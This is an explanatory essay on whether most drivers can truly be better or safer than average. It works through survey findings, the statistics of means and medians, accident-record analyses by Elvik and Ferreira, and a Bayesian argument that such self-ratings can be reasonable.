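Parents are less likely to rate their child's driving above average than drivers are to rate their own. *Driving habits of teens and young adults* (Mott Poll, 2026), which surveyed a nationally representative sample, found that 53 percent of parents rated their child's driving ability as about average and 43 percent as better. More than half of the parents had seen their child drive unsafely, but the poll found that this did not affect their ratings.

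### Age, experience and sex

In the study by Koppel and colleagues, older and more experienced drivers rated themselves higher on both safety and skill. Across all the traits and abilities that Zell and colleagues covered, by contrast, the better-than-average effect shrinks with age, from an estimated 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at 70. Driving may be different because people practice it for decades. A middle-aged driver who compares himself with everyone in his state, including teenagers, also has some grounds for a high rating.

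New drivers can still overrate themselves more than experienced drivers do, even if they give themselves lower ratings. *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers* compared drivers' self-ratings with the scores that other drivers gave them. First-year drivers gave themselves an average of 6.91, while other first-year drivers gave them 6.24 and drivers with more than three years of experience gave them 5.35. The more experienced group rated themselves lower than others rated them.

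The evidence is mixed on whether women rate themselves lower than men. In the LendingTree poll, 64 percent of men said their skills were above average, but only 45 percent of women did, short of the usual majority. Koppel and colleagues found that women rated themselves lower than men on the seven-point scale and rated their skill lower on the scale with "50% (average)", but found no such difference on Svenson's boxes. This may be because women are more willing than men to call themselves average when they have the option, but the researchers did not test this.

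Zell and colleagues found almost identical effects for men and women in seven studies that reported both, though these studies were not specifically about driving. *Mobile Phone Use “on the Road”*, a study of young drivers, describes earlier findings on sex and driving confidence as unclear, since some researchers found no difference and others found that men were more confident.

### Other countries

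Surveys in the 1980s found the effect outside the United States. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* cites a British study in which drivers rated themselves safer and more skilled than both their peers and the average driver in the country.

There is much less evidence from outside the West. Of the 291 samples in the meta-analysis, 222 came from a group that includes Americans, Britons and Australians, and only 36 were East Asian. In 11 studies that compared the two groups directly, the effect was 0.98 for Western participants and 0.40 for East Asians. But three of those studies separated individualistic traits, such as being independent, from collectivistic ones, such as being cooperative. East Asians showed a much smaller effect than Westerners for individualistic traits and about the same effect for collectivistic ones. Three studies of personality are weak evidence about driving,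 but if driving follows the same pattern, East Asian drivers might be more likely to rate themselves above average in consideration than in skill.

Some research in other countries measures drivers' confidence without asking them to compare themselves with others. In *Determinants of self-efficacy of driving behavior among young adults in the UAE*, young drivers in the United Arab Emirates rated how safely they drove before and after a session in a driving simulator. Their average score fell from 4.02 to 3.69, and women's scores fell more than men's. They might also have lowered their opinion of other people's driving.

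## How many people can be above the mean or the median?

All but one of the people in a group can be above its mean, but no more than half can be above its median. The 54 to 93 percent of drivers in the surveys could therefore all be above the mean, but they could not all be above the median if the drivers who answered are typical of the group they compared themselves with.

### All but one

A person's deviation is their score minus the mean. For n people, the deviations add up to the total of the scores minus n times the mean. That sum is zero, because the mean is the total divided by n. If everyone were above the mean, every deviation would be positive and the sum could not be zero, so at least one person must be at or below the mean.

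A single low score can put everyone else above the mean. If n − 1 people score 50 and the last scores 0, everyone but the last person is above the mean. Benoît and Dubra (2007) use this example with ten people in *Overconfidence?* to argue that the mean is the wrong standard for judging whether a group is overconfident.

*driving above average* (2016), a blog post, applies the result to drivers, provided one of them is "terrible enough to drag down the mean". How bad that driver must be depends on how much the others' scores differ. If the others all have the same score, the worst driver only has to score slightly lower. But suppose there are ten drivers, and nine of them score 46, 47 and so on up to 54. Those nine average 50, so the worst driver must score less than 10 for the one with 46 to be above the mean of all ten.

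For all but one of n drivers to be above the mean, the worst driver must score below the second worst by more than n − 1 times the distance between the second worst and the average of everyone but the worst. With 10 drivers and a distance of 4 points, the gap must be more than 36 points. With 1,000 drivers and the same distance, the gap would have to be more than 3,996 points, which is impossible on a test scored from 0 to 100. In a large group, then, all but one can be above the mean only if the others are nearly equal or the worst is extremely far below them.

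Legs are the usual example because nearly everyone has the same number. In *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, Moore credits Shane Frederick with observing that more than 99 percent of people have more legs than average. The Open University explains that if all the legs were shared out equally, each person would have slightly fewer than two. If 1,000 people in a million had one leg and the rest had two, the mean would be 1.999, and 999,000 people would be above it by a thousandth of a leg.

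### Why the median stops at half

Suppose the scores are ranked from worst to best. With an odd number of people, say 11, the median is the sixth score. The first six people are at or below it, so at most five can be above it. With an even number, say 10, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. The first five people can't be above it, so again at most five can. This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so at most half of a group can be above its median, however skewed the distribution.

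Taylor and Brown wrote in a well-known 1988 psychology article that it is "logically impossible for most people to be better than average". Benoît and Dubra, who quote the article, think that researchers on overconfidence have the median in mind, whether or not they say so.

Ties at the median can leave well under half of people above it. NRICH's *Number of Arms*, a school mathematics puzzle, asks how likely it is that the next person you meet has more arms than average. This is almost certain if "average" means the mean, but impossible if it means the median, which is two, because nobody has three.

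At most half of a group can be above the median, but at least half are always at or above it, and if everyone ties, the whole group is at the median. All drivers could therefore be correct in saying "I am no worse than the median driver", but at most half could be correct in saying they are better.

Ties among drivers come mostly from crude measurement. If most drivers have no accidents in a given year, the median is zero, and nobody can be safer than the median driver by that count. Comparing drivers by their expected accident rates, the number of accidents each would have per year in the long run, removes most of the ties, because two drivers with no accidents last year can have quite different expected rates.

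### The price of 80 percent

Deviations from the mean add up to zero. If 80 percent of a group are above the mean by an average of *a* points, the other 20 percent must be below it by an average of 4*a*, since there are only a quarter as many of them. For example, if 100 drivers take a test with a mean score of 70, and 80 of them average 75, the remaining 20 must average 50.

The same balance applies to risk, except that the better drivers are below the mean. If 80 percent of drivers have an expected accident rate 10 percent below the mean, the rest must average 40 percent above it. Because an accident rate can't be negative, the other 20 percent can average at most five times the mean, and only if the 80 percent never have an accident.

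Cantelli's inequality also limits how far above the mean such a large majority can be. If Z is a person's score in standard deviations above the mean, then for any v of zero or more, the share of people with Z of at least v is at most 1/(1 + v²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type*, give a short proof that the share of people whose Z is at least v can't exceed 1/(1 + v²). For each person, take the square of (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²). This is never negative, and it is at least 1 for anyone whose Z is at least v, so its average over the whole group can't be smaller than the share of people who score that high. Since Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v². Dividing this by (1 + v²)² gives the limit.

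For a share of 80 percent, 1/(1 + v²) has to be at least 0.8, so v can be at most 0.5. 80 percent of drivers therefore can't all be more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Ion and colleagues show that only one distribution reaches this limit. It has just two values, with 80 percent of people half a standard deviation above the mean and the other 20 percent two standard deviations below it.

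The 100 drivers above fit this pattern if 80 of them score exactly 75 and 20 score exactly 50. The squared deviations from the mean are 25 for the first group and 400 for the second. Their average is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 400 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. The better drivers are therefore 5 points, or half a standard deviation, above the mean.

This limit also applies to the average of the 80 percent, so a few brilliant drivers among them could not raise that average above it. If the 80 percent are ahead of the mean by *a* on average and the others are behind it by 4*a*, the difference between the groups contributes 0.8*a*² + 0.2 × 16*a*² = 4*a*² to the variance. The total variance can't be smaller than this, so *a* is at most half a standard deviation. The table gives the same calculation for other majorities.

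| Share above the mean | Average shortfall of the rest, per point that the majority is ahead | Largest possible average lead of the majority, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.10 |

Eighty percent of drivers can be half a standard deviation above the mean, a medium effect by the usual convention, but only if the other 20 percent are far worse.

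### What the shape of the distribution allows

These limits cover every possible distribution, including odd ones with only two scores. The limit is much lower for many familiar distributions, including the normal, uniform and exponential, which are all log-concave. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density curve never bends upward, so it has a single peak and its tails thin out at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution.

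For any log-concave distribution, the share above the mean is between 1/e and 1 − 1/e, or about 37 and 63 percent. Fradelizi, Gavalakis and Rapaport (2026), in *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality*, describe this as the functional version of Grünbaum's geometric result that cutting a convex solid in two through its center of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume in each piece. *Comparing moments of real log-concave random variables* (2022) applies the inequality to a log-concave quantity with a mean of zero, which must have at least a 1/e chance of being negative.

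The limit on the share of drivers who can be above the mean follows from their ranks. Let F(x) be the share of drivers who score x or less. If the scores have a log-concave distribution, log F is concave, meaning it never bends upward. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a concave function at the mean is at least the mean of its values, so log F at the mean score is at least the average of log F over all drivers.

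F at a driver's own score is his position in the ranking, written as a fraction, and these fractions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the scores are. Their natural logarithms therefore average −1, so F at the mean score is at least 1/e. This means that at least about 37 percent of the drivers are at or below the mean, and at most about 63 percent are above it.

In a normal or uniform distribution, exactly half of people are above the mean. Among log-concave distributions, the exponential is the extreme case. If accident rates were exponentially distributed, 63 percent of drivers would be safer than the mean. The exponential distribution is strongly skewed, so skew alone does not justify a figure of 80 percent. If 80 percent of a representative group said that they were above the mean of a log-concave distribution, at least about 17 percent of the group would be wrong.

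Requiring only a single peak does not lower the limit in this way. Suppose that 80 drivers score 80 and the other 20 are spread evenly between 40 and 80. The scores have one peak, at 80, and their mean is 76. All 80 drivers at the peak are above the mean, and so are about two of the others. Moving more drivers from the tail to the peak brings the share above the mean as close to 100 percent as one likes.

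If a distribution has a single peak, a given share of people can't be as far above the mean. Ion and colleagues prove a version of Cantelli's inequality for such distributions. By their formula, 80 percent of people can all be at least 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, but no further, whereas the limit for distributions of any shape is 0.5. As the required distance above the mean shrinks to zero, the share of people who can be that far above it rises to 100 percent.

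### How unequal would drivers have to be?

The two-value and single-spike examples are artificial. A more natural way to get 80 percent is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. It is a reasonable first guess for risk if risk factors multiply each other's effects, so that drinking might double whatever risk the driver already had. The lognormal has one peak, but its upper tail thins out too slowly for it to be log-concave.

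Suppose the logarithm of risk is normally distributed across drivers, with standard deviation σ. The median risk is at the center of that distribution, and the mean risk is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The logarithm of the mean risk is therefore σ²/2 above the center, which is σ/2 standard deviations. The share of drivers with less than the mean risk is Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its center.

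To make this share 80 percent, σ/2 must be about 0.84, so σ is about 1.68. The mean risk is then about four times the median. The driver at the 90th percentile of risk is about 75 times as dangerous as the driver at the 10th, because the two are 2.56 standard deviations apart on the logarithmic scale and e^(2.56 × 1.68) is about 75.

Smaller majorities require far less inequality in how dangerous drivers are. For 90 percent of drivers to be safer than the mean, the 90th-percentile driver has to be about 700 times as dangerous as the 10th. The ratio required is only about 15 for 70 percent of drivers and less than 4 for 60 percent.

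If risk follows a lognormal distribution and 80 percent of drivers are below the mean, those drivers account for 20 percent of the total risk, and the remaining 20 percent of drivers account for the other 80. On average, the safer group has a quarter of the mean risk and the more dangerous group has four times the mean. The safer group's average is therefore below the overall mean by 0.75 of that mean, and the more dangerous group's average is above it by 3 times the mean, which is the 4-to-1 balance again. Checking whether real drivers' risks are this unequal requires accident records.

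### The mean depends on the unit

Three drivers cover a 10-kilometer course in 5, 8 and 12 minutes. Their mean time is 8 minutes and 20 seconds, so two of the three are faster than the mean. Their average speeds are 120, 75 and 50 kilometers per hour. The mean of these is about 82, so only one of the three is faster than the mean. The times and speeds describe the same driving, but the middle driver is better than the mean on one measure and worse on the other, while being the median on both.

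Changing minutes to seconds, or kilometers to miles, doesn't change how many drivers are better than the mean, because it stretches the whole scale evenly. Changing time to speed stretches some parts of the scale more than others. This can move the mean past some of the drivers, but it can't move the median past anyone, because the drivers stay in the same order. Similarly, with the lognormal risks, 80 percent of drivers are better than the mean risk, but only 50 percent are better than the mean of the logarithm of risk, which is normally distributed.

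If no two drivers tie, a change of scale can put any number of them above the mean, from one to all but one. With ten drivers, for example, stretching the gap between the seventh best and the eighth best until it is far larger than any other gap puts the best seven above the mean. The drivers then form two tight clusters with the mean between them.

Accidents can be counted, but driving skill has no natural unit. An examiner can make a perfect parking maneuver worth 5 points or 50, and changing the marking scheme may change the share of drivers above the mean even if their ranking stays the same. Whether most drivers are above the mean in skill therefore can't be settled until someone chooses how to score it, but under any scheme, most drivers can't be above the median.

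Some changes of measure also change how drivers rank. *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren* ("Is it possible that most drivers are safer than the average driver?"; Elvik, 2013) gives figures from earlier research on drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,300 kilometers a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometers, and those who drove about 25,500 had 5.8. The second group was more than twelve times as safe per kilometer but had more accidents per year, an estimated 0.148 against 0.092.

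Elvik prefers to count accidents per year, because the rate per kilometer falls so steeply as people drive more. A driver who covers long distances could reasonably prefer the rate per kilometer, and whether he is in the safer half may depend on which measure is used.

### Which surveys does the skew objection reach?

Elvik's paper largely overlaps with *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average*, and both defend drivers against the charge that their claim is impossible. The defense, which one could call the skew objection, is that the charge depends on accidents being normally distributed, and they aren't. This is a good reply to people who make that assumption about the mean. Elvik quotes Svenson, Fischhoff and MacGregor, who wrote in 1985 that it is "no more possible for most people to be safer than average" than for most to have above-average intelligence. The comparison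 is a poor one because psychologists scale IQ scores to fit a normal distribution, which puts the mean at the median, and nobody scales accident numbers this way.

The objection does not apply to Svenson's 1981 survey, because the students ranked themselves and skew does not affect a ranking. Elvik begins with this survey, but he also notes that Svenson treated the driver at the 50th percentile as average.

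The objection also fails for the two percentile scales that Koppel and colleagues used, provided that the respondents were typical drivers. One of the scales had "50% (average)" in the middle, which indicated that "average" meant the median.

The objection applies more to surveys that mention an "average driver" without defining one. In the 1986 study *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*, everyone who rated themselves better than "an average driver" could have been right if they were thinking of the mean. The same goes for polls that ask whether people drive better than average. But the objection depends on having a unit of measurement as well as a skewed distribution, and it's not clear what the unit would be for being wise, considerate or responsible. The objection is strongest when a survey asks about accidents or safety, where there is at least something to count.

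Even then, it is harder to defend drivers who say how far above average they are. On the seven-point scale that Koppel and colleagues used, 4 meant "average", and the mean rating for safety was 5.5. If all the drivers had rated themselves correctly against the mean, on a scale with equal steps, the deviations would have added up to zero and the mean rating would have been 4. Instead, for every 100 drivers, 81 put themselves above average, by a total of about 154 points. The other 19 could not have balanced this, because even if they had all chosen the lowest rating, they would have been only 57 points below average in total.

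The steps on the scale may not be equal, since "far below average" covers everyone from the merely bad to the catastrophic. But only about 3 of the 100 drivers rated themselves below average, while the typical driver in the majority claimed to be about two steps above the mean. For all the answers to be right, those few would have to average about 60 steps below it.

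## Do accident records show that most drivers are safer than the mean?

Accident records show that most drivers have fewer accidents than the mean. That doesn't make all of them safer than the mean, because many drivers with clean records owe them to luck. The most widely used data sets suggest that about 60 to 65 percent of drivers are safer than the mean, although they do not rule out 80 percent.

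Elvik distinguishes the accidents on a driver's record from the driver's long-run expected rate, because chance strongly influences a record of one to three years. He therefore uses the records to estimate expected rates, and then counts the drivers whose estimate is below the mean. His 11 data sets cover ordinary drivers in Connecticut, California, North Carolina, Ontario and Norway, and bus drivers in Northern Ireland.

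In every data set, most drivers are safer than the mean. Their share is about 60 to 90 percent in the Norwegian version of the paper and about 70 to 90 percent in the abstract of *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average*. In most data sets, this majority is only 10 to 20 percent safer than the mean. Elvik concludes that many drivers who call themselves safer than average may be right, but not that all of them are.

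### Regression to the mean

The oldest of these data sets, from a study T. W. Forbes published in 1939, shows why the records need adjusting. It covers the accidents of 29,531 Connecticut drivers over two three-year periods.

| Accidents in 1931–33 | Drivers | Average accidents per driver in 1934–36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,259 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2,874 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 357 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.70 |

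The ten drivers with four accidents in the first period averaged less than one in the second, while those with none went on to have one accident for every ten drivers. Neither group's driving is likely to have changed that much. Statisticians call this shift toward the average regression to the mean. An unusually high or low result usually owes something to chance, and because the luck doesn't carry over, the next result tends to be closer to the average. But some of the difference between the drivers was real, since those with four accidents in the first period still averaged seven times as many in the second as those with none.

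Elvik's formula estimates how much of a driver's record to put down to luck:

E(m|x) = x + [E(x)/Var(x)] × (E(x) − x)

Here x is the number of accidents on a driver's record, E(x) is the group's mean, Var(x) is the variance of the records, and E(m|x) is the expected accident rate of a driver with that record. The formula moves each driver's record toward the group's mean, and the ratio E(x)/Var(x) determines how far.

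If all drivers had the same expected rate and accidents happened at random, the number per driver would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The ratio of mean to variance would then be 1, and every driver's estimate would be the group's mean, whatever their record. If expected rates differ, the variance of the records is the mean plus the variance of those rates. The ratio is therefore the proportion of the variation that comes from chance. For the Connecticut drivers it is 0.126/0.145, or about 87 percent.

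### Burg's drivers

Albert Burg, a researcher at the University of California, collected the accident records of drivers he recruited in the 1960s as they stood in line to renew their licenses at California motor vehicle offices. Of the 7,841 drivers in Elvik's table, 6,285 had no accident in the first three years, 1,248 had one, and 308 had two or more. Together they had 1,934 accidents, a mean of 0.247 per driver, so the 80 percent with no accidents were below the mean and everyone else was above it.

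The variance was 0.303, so the ratio is 0.247/0.303, or 0.814. For a driver with no accidents, the formula gives 0 + 0.814 × 0.247 = 0.201 accidents per three years. For a driver with one, it gives 1 + 0.814 × (0.247 − 1) = 0.387.

Over the next three years, the drivers who had been free of accidents averaged 0.230 accidents each. Elvik's estimate for them was 0.214, after he raised it to account for a slight increase in accidents across the whole group. Drivers with one accident in the first period averaged 0.356 in the second, compared with a corrected estimate of 0.411. Those with two averaged 0.500, compared with 0.608.

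Elvik considers the estimates very accurate on the whole, and they are much better than assuming that everyone will repeat their record. But for Burg's drivers they exaggerate the gap between drivers with good and bad records. The same is true in North Carolina, where drivers with one accident averaged 0.216 accidents in the second period instead of the 0.267 that the formula gives. This is probably because the formula treats a driver's expected accident rate as fixed, while people get older, move house and change jobs.

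### Lucky drivers

The formula uses only a driver's record, so it gives all 6,285 accident-free drivers the same estimate, 0.201. Everyone else gets at least 0.387. The mean lies between these two values, so the drivers who count as "safer than the mean" are exactly those with a clean record. Elvik's adjustment changes how much safer these drivers appear to be, but it doesn't change their share of all drivers.

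The figure of 0.201 is an average for a large group that includes both very safe drivers and dangerous ones who got through three years without an accident. Although that average is below the mean, some drivers in the group may not be.

Chance alone can produce almost as many clean records. If all of Burg's drivers had had the same expected accident rate, about 78 percent would have had no accident in three years, compared with the actual 80 percent. Crum, in *The Highway Safety Problem*, made this comparison for the Connecticut drivers in the 1930s. Over six years, 23,881 of them had no accident, while 23,234 would be expected to have none by chance alone. Crum took the 647 extra drivers as a sign that a fairly large group was unusually free from accidents. But the comparison also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of how safe a driver is.

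Under Elvik's method, no driver would count as safer than the mean if all drivers were exactly alike, because the ratio would be 1. But if the variance of the records were even slightly greater than the mean, every accident-free driver's estimate would fall below the mean. The share of drivers classed as safer would then jump from zero to 78 percent, even though the drivers were still practically identical.

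The share also depends on how long researchers track the drivers. Ferreira (1971) followed Burg's sample year by year in *The Effect of Removing Accident Repeaters From the Road*. The table gives the percentage of drivers who had not yet had a recorded accident.

| Years of records | Drivers with no accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 6 | 66% |

By Elvik's method, 93 percent of these people would count as safer than the mean after one year, and 66 percent of the same people after six years. Drivers in the sample had a recorded accident about once every 12 years on average. A driver with that expected rate would have only about a 2 percent chance of keeping a clean record over a driving lifetime of 48 years.

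This also explains why, as Elvik notes, the share of drivers who are safer than the mean tends to be smaller where the average number of accidents is higher. The Northern Irish bus drivers are at the low end of his range. The largest group of them averaged 1.29 accidents in the first period, so a driver with one accident was below the mean, and 64 percent had one or none. Bus drivers may differ less from each other than other drivers do, but the share would fall as accidents accumulated even if they differed just as much.

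In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) uses the skewed distribution of accidents to defend drivers more boldly than Elvik does. He argues that if better driving means fewer accidents, most drivers' belief that they are better than average is "actually true", because about 80 percent of American drivers have fewer accidents than the mean. He cites an analysis that he and Mousavi published in 2011. But the 80 percent is the share of drivers who had fewer accidents than the mean, while his argument depends on the share whose expected accident rate is below the mean.

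The omission is surprising because Gigerenzer's main complaint in the article is that researchers see biases where there are none, partly because they overlook the peculiarities of small samples. A few years of one person's driving is a very small sample of accidents. Gigerenzer concedes that researchers can avoid the problem of skew by asking about percentiles, but adds that drivers can still choose what to count as good driving, such as driving faster or not getting tired.

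### How many drivers have expected rates below the mean?

Elvik stops at the averages for each group, but his tables contain enough information to estimate how many drivers have expected accident rates below the mean. The variance of Burg's records was 0.3029 and the mean was 0.2467. The difference, 0.0562, is the variance of the drivers' expected rates. The estimate also requires assuming a shape for the distribution of those rates.

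The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for quantities that can't be negative. Researchers have used it for accidents since Greenwood and Woods studied industrial workers in 1919. Its shape depends on k, the square of the mean divided by the variance. For Burg's drivers, k is 0.0608/0.0562, or about 1.08. A gamma distribution with that k has about 63 percent of its values below the mean, as does the exponential distribution, which is the gamma with k = 1.

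The table shows the same calculation for the other two data sets. The last column uses a lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance instead of the gamma distribution.

| Drivers | Clean record | Below the mean, if rates are gamma | Below the mean, if rates are lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Burg), 3 years | 80% | 63% | 66% |
| Connecticut (Forbes), 3 years | 89% | 64% | 67% |
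| North Carolina, 2 years | 89% | 65% | 68% |

Most drivers are therefore safer than the mean under either assumption, and Elvik is right that the claim is possible. But this majority is much smaller than the number of drivers with clean records.

The gamma distribution also gives an estimate of how often a driver's record would mislead him. Out of 1,000 drivers like Burg's, about 800 would have no accidents in three years, and about 235 of those would have an expected rate above the mean. Of the 200 or so who had an accident, about 60 would be safer than the mean. So if drivers used their own records to judge which side of the mean they were on, about three in ten would be wrong.

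*Interpreting Accident Statistics* (Ferreira, 1971) tests the gamma assumption on all six years of Burg's data by comparing the records with the predictions of two models. One model assumes that all drivers are equally likely to have accidents, and the other assumes that their expected rates follow a gamma distribution. The equal-risk model predicts 4,789 drivers without an accident and the gamma model predicts 5,140, while the actual number was 5,147. The gamma model is also close for drivers with one, two, three and more accidents. Ferreira's value for k is 1.40, which puts about 61 percent of the drivers below the mean.

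The second period of each data set gives another way to estimate the variance of the expected rates. The covariance between the two periods measures any tendency for the same people to have accidents in both, and if luck doesn't carry over, that tendency must come from lasting differences between them. When the covariance replaces the first period's variance, 61 percent of Burg's drivers fall below the mean, as do 63 percent in both Connecticut and North Carolina. These figures are slightly lower than those in the table because the lasting differences are smaller than Elvik's formula implies.

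### Could a small group of dangerous drivers make it 80 percent?

The mean and variance alone do not determine what share of drivers have accident rates below the mean. Suppose 80 percent of Burg's drivers had an expected rate of 0.128 accidents per three years, or one every 23 years, and the other 20 percent had a rate of 0.721, or about one every four years. This population would have the same mean and variance as the gamma distribution, but 80 percent of its drivers would be safer than the mean.

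The records can't tell the two apart. The table compares the number of drivers that each assumption predicts with the actual number.

| Accidents in 3 years | Actual | Gamma | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,285 | 6,279 | 6,281 |
| 1 | 1,248 | 1,261 | 1,257 |
| 2 | 248 | 244 | 243 |
| 3 | 51 | 46 | 50 |
| 4 or more | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The gamma distribution and the 80–20 split into two groups both fit almost perfectly. Over six years, the gamma distribution fits better. It predicts 586 drivers with two accidents and the split predicts about 557, compared with an actual number of 595. Even then, chance could easily produce a misfit as large as the split's.

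A smooth range of expected accident rates is more plausible, however, than exactly two kinds of driver. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (2020) examined about 140,000 driving records and found that the risk of a later accident was higher for young people, men, and people with more previous accidents or traffic citations. Some of these factors vary by degrees. If expected rates follow a gamma distribution, their variance would have to be about eight times what Burg's records imply for 80 percent of drivers to be safer than the mean.

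People who blame most accidents on a few bad drivers often have a much smaller group in mind than one driver in five. Ferreira quotes the claim that 6 percent of families accounted for at least 45 percent of accidents. Such figures are almost inevitable when records cover a short period. In any single week, fewer than 1 percent of drivers have all the accidents, even if all drivers are equally likely to crash. Under the gamma distribution Ferreira fitted, the most dangerous 7 percent of drivers account for 22 percent of accidents in the long run. Fewer than one driver in a thousand could expect an accident at least every two years, and these drivers account for less than half of 1 percent of accidents.

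The North Carolina records lead to a similar conclusion. Stewart and Campbell (1972), in *The Statistical Association Between Past and Future Accidents and Violations*, followed 2,502,240 drivers from December 1966 to November 1970. Only 711 of them had four or more accidents in the first two years. More than half of the 711 had none in the next two years, and the 711 as a group accounted for 0.16 percent of the accidents.

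The 89 percent of drivers with clean records in the first two years had 80.5 percent of the accidents in the next two. Their accident rate was therefore only about 10 percent below the mean. As Stewart and Campbell observe, most accidents happen to people with clean recent records.

California DMV (2020) also found that most drivers have very good records, in a compilation of about 200,000 records running through 1991. Fewer than 1 percent met the state's definition of a negligent driver, which depends on points for accidents and violations. As with the clean records in the older data, many drivers without points could have been lucky.

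A small group of drivers may affect the mean more for fatal accidents than for accidents in general. Ferreira cites estimates from the 1960s that 6 percent of drivers were alcoholics and that about a quarter of fatal accidents involved alcoholics. If the other 94 percent of drivers shared the remaining fatal accidents equally, each would be about 20 percent below the mean. Those drivers differ in risk, so the share who are safer than the mean would be lower than 94 percent, but it could well be higher than the share for accidents of every kind.

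Drowsiness among truck drivers is another example. The National Academies, in an appendix on the statistics of driver risk, describe a study in which researchers filmed 80 drivers at work for a week. The drivers averaged 6.7 episodes of drowsiness. If the episodes had been distributed by chance alone, hardly any driver would have got through the week without one, but 29 did, and 11 drivers had 54 percent of the episodes.

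The episodes were so frequent that one week was enough to show that chance alone did not explain the differences between drivers. Those differences might have been lasting, or some drivers might only have had a bad week. Accidents are so rare that even several years of records leave much more doubt about whether such differences are due to chance.

### Unreported accidents and fault

Official records leave out most accidents. In Burg's data, an accident counted only if someone was hurt or the damage came to more than $100. Ferreira cites a National Safety Council estimate that drivers report between a quarter and a third of all accidents to the state. If Burg's records contain a random third of his drivers' accidents and the gamma distribution holds, only about 57 percent of the drivers really had no accident in the three years. Elvik's method would then classify 57 percent of them, instead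 of 80 percent, as safer than the mean, although their driving would have been the same.

The records also include accidents that were somebody else's fault. About three quarters of accidents involved at least two vehicles, and California entered such an accident on the record of each driver. Burg's data do not show who was to blame. Ferreira makes a rough adjustment by assuming that drivers in the sample were responsible for all of their single-vehicle accidents and half of the others, or 62.5 percent of the total.

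If fault were a matter of luck, keeping only the accidents for which the driver was to blame would raise the share of drivers with a clean record to about 87 percent. So 57, 80 or 87 percent of the same drivers could appear "safer than the mean", depending on whether one counts all accidents, reported ones or at-fault ones. The share whose expected accident rate is below the mean would be 63 percent in all three cases.

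Causing an accident is probably not just bad luck, however. A careful driver hit from behind at a red light has an accident on his record, and so does the driver who hit him. Af Wåhlberg argues in *The effect of driver improvement interventions on crash involvement* that counting all crashes, instead of only those a driver caused, can hide real differences between drivers. Records of blameworthy accidents might therefore show a more unequal distribution, with a larger majority of drivers below the mean. Ferreira had no such records for a large sample over several years. He also warns that leaving out accidents a driver didn't cause reduces the number of accidents, so researchers need even longer records to separate differences between drivers from chance.

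### Distance driven

Elvik counts accidents per year, so a retired man who drives only on Sundays can count as safer than the mean without driving well, because he has few opportunities to crash. If a few people drove much farther than everyone else, most drivers could have fewer accidents per year than the mean even if everyone were equally careful and skilled.

Accidents rise much less than in proportion to distance driven. In the figures Elvik quotes for drivers aged 26 to 40, the group that drove farthest covered 20 times the distance of the group that drove least, but had only 1.6 times as many accidents per year. People who drive a lot may have more practice and may do more of their driving on safer roads. If accidents are spread much more unevenly than this 1.6-fold difference, distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

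The choice between accidents per year and accidents per kilometer can still reverse the result. Elvik's figures include a middle group, which drove about 8,500 kilometers a year.

| Average distance per year | Accidents per year | Accidents per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,272 km | 0.092 | 72.4 |
| 8,497 km | 0.125 | 14.7 |
| 25,536 km | 0.148 | 5.8 |

Suppose the three groups are the same size and everyone within a group is alike. The mean is then about 0.122 accidents per year, and only the group that drives least is below it, so a third of drivers are safer than the mean. Per million kilometers, the mean is about 31 accidents, and the other two groups are below it, so two thirds of drivers are safer than the mean, none of whom were safer than the mean per year.

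## Can most drivers reasonably believe that they are in the better half?

Most drivers can reasonably believe that they are probably in the better half, provided they are not very sure of it. At most half of all drivers can be in the better half, but a belief can be reasonable and still be false. Benoît and Dubra (*Apparent Overconfidence*, 2011) argue that better-than-average results alone cannot show overconfidence, and they identify the kinds of data that can. By their standard, reasonable people could have produced most of the survey results on skill, but American drivers rank their own safety too high.

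### A period without an accident

Benoît and Dubra imagine a large population with equal numbers of good, middling and bad drivers. In any one period, a bad driver has a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, a middling driver has a 2/5 chance, and a good driver never causes one. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which group he belongs to, so at first each driver can only assume that he is average. Then they all drive for one period. With 450 drivers, the expected results are:

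| Group | Drivers | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Middling | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Bad | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| All | 450 | 270 | 180 |

A driver who had no accident is one of 270 people, of whom 150 are good, 90 middling and 30 bad. The chance that he is good is therefore 5/9, the chance that he is middling is 1/3, and the chance that he is bad is 1/9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

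P(good | no accident) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

The median driver is middling, so each of the 270 drivers is more likely than not to be above the median. Each also has an expected 2/9 chance of an accident in the next period, compared with 2/5 for the median driver and for the population as a whole. So 60 percent of the drivers should rate themselves better than average, whether they take "average" to be the median or the mean.

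Of the 270 drivers, 120 are not above the median, but they have reasoned just as well as the other 150. The 180 drivers who had an accident know that they are not good, and each puts the chance that he is bad at 2/3. Most of the 450 drivers rate themselves above average, but their beliefs are correct on average, because their estimates of their own chance of being good add up to 270 × 5/9, or 150, which is the number of good drivers.

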